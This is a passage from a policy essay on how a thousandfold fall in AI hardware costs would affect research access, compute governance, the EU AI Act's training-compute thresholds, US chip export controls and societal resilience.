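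The largest companies increased their spending even as training became cheaper. According to Epoch AI, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year between mid-2023 and early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by 23%. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485bn in January to $730bn in July. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it in total. Nobody knows what the companies would have spent without DeepSeek, and much of the money goes on inference rather than training. Still, an elevenfold saving did not narrow the gap in spending, which is a reason to doubt that cheaper hardware would.

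### Public machines and open models

Governments can widen access without waiting for new kinds of hardware. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) provides public computing for research, and the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) adds a £750m supercomputer to it. The United States began piloting a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. The British machine costs roughly $1bn. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so $1bn is about nine days of its spending. Shared among many research groups, the supercomputer won't train a frontier model, but it could support many smaller projects, and the groups won't each have to buy a cluster.

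Overall, the plan, worth more than £1.1bn in public and private money, helps hardware companies more than researchers who need hardware. The government has set aside £400m of the supercomputer's budget for specialised chips, starting with £150m for new inference chips, to give British firms an early customer. That may help start-ups like those Bramhavar funds, but a researcher who wants to pre-train a model might get more from £400m of ordinary GPUs.

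Public ownership and cheap hardware would work well together. At a thousandth of today's prices, £750m would buy as much compute as £750bn does now, which is more than the AI capital spending forecast for 2026. Companies could buy the same hardware, but academics would have a publicly owned share that no company could outbid them for. At present, though, companies' share of the world's AI supercomputers is growing, having doubled from 40% in 2019 to 80%, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*.

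Open-weight models already help most researchers more than cheaper hardware would. Someone who downloads one skips pre-training, the most expensive stage. Fine-tuning and other work after pre-training took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at the same rental rate. Many university groups could afford that without new hardware, although newer models often need far more computing at this stage. But researchers depend on a company being willing to release its model, and they can't change the decisions it made during pre-training. Someone who wants to test a different architecture or training method at full scale still has to pay for a full-scale run.

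### What cheaper inference would do

ARIA's recent emphasis on inference would help some of these people because training now includes repeated inference, as Bramhavar recognised. In one common method, a model attempts thousands of problems, a program checks the answers, and training then strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. If producing the attempts takes 80% of the compute, inference at a thousandth of the price would make this stage of training about five times cheaper. Researchers could also test models more thoroughly and generate more training data.

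Pre-training would benefit much less. An inference chip does not have to support backpropagation or the constant communication between chips that comes with it. A chip that saves energy by holding a finished model's weights in place may also be slow to change them.

Cheaper inference could even increase the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's $2.7bn inference bill in 2025 was equal to about two-thirds of what it spent on compute for research and training. If that bill had almost disappeared while the company's prices stayed the same, it could have spent the savings on larger training runs. Competition would probably force it to pass some of the savings on to customers, who would get cheaper access to its models but no greater ability to train their own.

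## Cheaper hardware and the control of AI through compute

Bramhavar wants compute to be cheap and easy to make. Many people who work on AI policy see an opportunity in compute being expensive and hard to make, because governments can control something scarce. Bramhavar took no position on this in his programme thesis, his interview with Genkina or his 2025 article. Policy researchers have connected hardware progress to this kind of control in general terms.

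*Compute governance* means using the supply, ownership or measurement of compute to monitor or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for it by comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI. A published algorithm is hard to restrict because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are easier to control because they can't be copied that way, and while one person uses a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

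Governments could therefore use chips to see who is training powerful models, direct compute towards useful work and stop developers who break the rules. The paper's proposals include compulsory reporting by cloud companies, an international chip register and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. Its authors disagree about which of these are desirable, but they argue that regulating finished models is not enough, because the models need little compute to run and can be stolen.

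### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues think compute is a good point of control because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it. ARIA aims to cut the cost of compute a thousandfold and to reduce reliance on leading-edge fabrication. Achieving these two aims would affect each property differently.

Large training runs are *detectable* because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues say the kind of site that trained GPT-4 draws more than 100 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Training on cheaper chips would be just as easy to detect if they used as much power as today's. The 90% cut in power use that Lumai claims would leave 10 megawatts, which is still conspicuous. A thousandfold cut would leave 100 kilowatts, less than one full rack of Nvidia's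 recent chips draws. The leading developers would probably keep filling the largest sites with bigger runs, so governments could still detect those, but they could no longer detect runs at today's level.

Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Cheap chips would still be excludable, but many more people would hold them. Few developers could afford a cluster like the one that trained GPT-4. At a thousandth of the price, thousands of companies could own one and use it without a cloud provider's permission.

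Compute is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and look up how fast they are. A cheaper digital chip would be as easy to measure as an expensive one, but analogue hardware might not be. This is an inference from how analogue hardware works, and ARIA has not reported it as a problem. A resistor grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does the equivalent of a million multiplications at a time, so regulators could agree on a conversion. Equilibrium propagation is harder to convert, because the circuit settles into a state without taking a definite number of steps. A GPU might need few or many operations to simulate it, depending on the accuracy required. Machines that calculate with light may also be hard to measure. One example is the Lumai system in Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, though it is for inference. Regulators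 might have to measure power, spending or the finished model's abilities instead of counting operations.

ARIA's second aim would weaken the last property, a *concentrated supply chain*, most directly. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC's best processes need. Many countries, including China, have factories that use older processes. If those factories could make competitive AI chips, decisions in Washington, The Hague and Taipei would matter much less. The scarce input would then be the chip's design, which, as information, has the weakness that Sastry and colleagues see in algorithms.

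Cheaper hardware would not remove the bottleneck immediately, because large systems might still need advanced memory and networking from a few suppliers, and a start-up could keep its design to itself for years. Sastry and colleagues list hardware progress among the threats to compute governance and recommend that governments regularly review which technologies they control.

### Crossing the 10²⁵ line

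The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. The time needed to reach the European threshold is then

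10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours

In October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals and $3.53 at advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates the run would cost between $19m and $24m. At a thousandth of the price it would cost between $19,000 and $24,000. The threshold would still apply, but a small company or a university group could afford to cross it, and would then take on duties that lawmakers wrote with large developers in mind.

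These figures are based on a thousandfold fall in the whole rental price. If only the servers became cheaper, and they make up 60% of a data centre's annual cost, the run would still cost $8m to $10m.

The number of models above the threshold is rising anyway. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. The Commission can raise its threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a model that was dangerous at 10²⁵ operations would still be dangerous when the leading developers were using 10²⁸. If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, regulators would have to choose between supervising a very large number of developers and ignoring capabilities that worry them today.

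Some critics think operations are the wrong thing to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek-V3, for example, competed with models trained on far more compute, though by the standard formula its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does with less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

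Inference makes the problem worse, because thresholds based on training compute do not count the computing a model does when it is used. A model that spends longer on each question, or produces many answers and picks the best, can do more than its training compute would suggest. The Scaling Inference Lab could therefore make models more capable in use without moving any of them closer to a legal threshold.

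Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that thresholds are insufficient alone and defend them as one tool among many. Training compute is easy to measure, and regulators can use it to identify models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, a promising replacement, and think regulators should also test capabilities. This is a good answer to Hooker as long as the threshold catches most dangerous models and few harmless ones. With much cheaper hardware, it would catch many more harmless models, while better algorithms and greater use of compute at inference would let more of the dangerous ones through.

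### How the United States uses its position

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview about the controls, Heim stresses that they apply to data-centre chips for training AI, not to the much simpler chips in tanks and rockets.

American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China while Congress was considering limits on remote access to similar chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls these moves mixed signals about American goals.

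The United States now restricts remote access to advanced chips too. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know their advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says it wants restrictions on remote access to match those on physical shipments.

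"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At the 40% efficiency assumed above, a cluster of that size would need just over a year to reach the European threshold. Its chips would cost up to $30m today, or $30,000 after a thousandfold cut. The rule is based on performance, so cheaper chips wouldn't change what it permits. But it depends on American legal power over a few suppliers, and Washington might have little control over a chip that a British company designed and an ordinary factory produced.

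The rule is too new to have a measured effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for what Chinese laboratories expect. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, and expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and said the new rule could delay the release until 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. Chip restrictions may slow a laboratory down, but they also give it a strong reason to find better algorithms.

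DeepSeek was short of chips, not money, as the American think tank IFP stressed in *The H20 Problem*. A laboratory in that position would find chips from ordinary factories more useful than cheaper chips from TSMC.

### Whether the bottleneck should stay

Supporters of the bottleneck can argue that losing it would be irreversible, because nobody could make the world forget how to build powerful chips in ordinary factories. Governments may not be using the bottleneck well yet, but they could learn to. Copies of a model that can help make a weapon may spread before anyone outside the company knows the model exists, and no government could recall them. The chance to intervene comes earlier, while the developer still needs a large and visible machine. A treaty to limit dangerous training would also need something that inspectors could count. On this view, a government should not pay to remove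 the bottleneck until it has another way to stop a dangerous project.

This argument relies heavily on what governments might do in future. The American rule distinguishes customers mainly by where they are headquartered, not by whether they train models safely, so it does nothing to stop a reckless American company. Someone who wants to keep the bottleneck for safety has to believe that governments will one day use it for that purpose, and that keeping it until then is worth the drawbacks.

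For people who worry about concentrated power, the high cost of compute is itself a danger. A government that can cut off a reckless developer's access to compute can do the same to a political opponent, a foreign competitor or a poor country. If only a few companies can train the strongest models, independent scientists can't repeat their experiments or check their safety claims, and voters have little influence over a technology that may change their work and politics. Regulators may also come to prefer a market of five companies because it is easy to supervise. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power and threats to privacy among the risks of their own proposals. Bramhavar's complaint that money decides who does AI research fits this view, although he was criticising cost rather than regulation.

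Sastry and colleagues suggest ways to oversee compute without concentrating control of it. Governments could exempt small-scale compute, add legal safeguards to any controls and use their influence over supply to give more people access. For instance, a public supercomputer would widen access and remain easy to monitor. That would satisfy some critics, but not those who distrust the government running it.

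Cheaper hardware might disappoint both groups. The performance effect would let the richest companies stay ahead, so power over the frontier could remain concentrated, while the access effect would put today's most worrying capabilities within reach of people nobody supervises. Breaking the supply bottleneck would increase competition more than a price cut would, because new suppliers could enter the market, but it would also weaken the government's control more.

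### Preparing for wide availability

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that go beyond making models safe and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They say societal resilience is the most neglected of these defences and "must become central". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but were not treated as a separate species.

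Resilience has an advantage over any control on chips because it helps wherever an attacker's model came from. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer whether the model was stolen, foreign or trained for £100,000. Such work is useful even if Bramhavar's programme fails, but becomes more urgent if the programme succeeds.

The difficulty is speed, since Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and this must apply to hospitals and power companies as well as to businesses adopting AI. Some attacks may also stay cheaper than the defences against them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position allows some control of compute, but they object to treating delay as the main plan.

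Society may have some time to prepare for new AI capabilities even without controls. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will usually discover these capabilities first. If a leading company finds that its model can hack into power stations, the stations' operators could prepare before smaller developers catch up.

The more suddenly hardware improves, the less time they get. Suppose the leader trains a model with 1,000 times as much compute as a small group can afford, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If chips also improve by 49% a year, as they do now, the group will match that model after about 4.6 years. If hardware instead improved a thousandfold over ten years, halving the price of compute each year, the group would catch up after about 3.9 years, roughly nine months sooner. If the whole thousandfold gain reached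 the market at once, the group could train an equivalent model almost immediately.

Even today, the warning period can be only months, because small groups can download models, such as GLM-5.3, that richer companies have trained. The leader may also miss a dangerous capability that others later bring out through fine-tuning or longer inference, or may find it and not disclose it. Sastry and colleagues also warn about dangerous narrow models that use little compute, and a small laboratory could be the first to build one.
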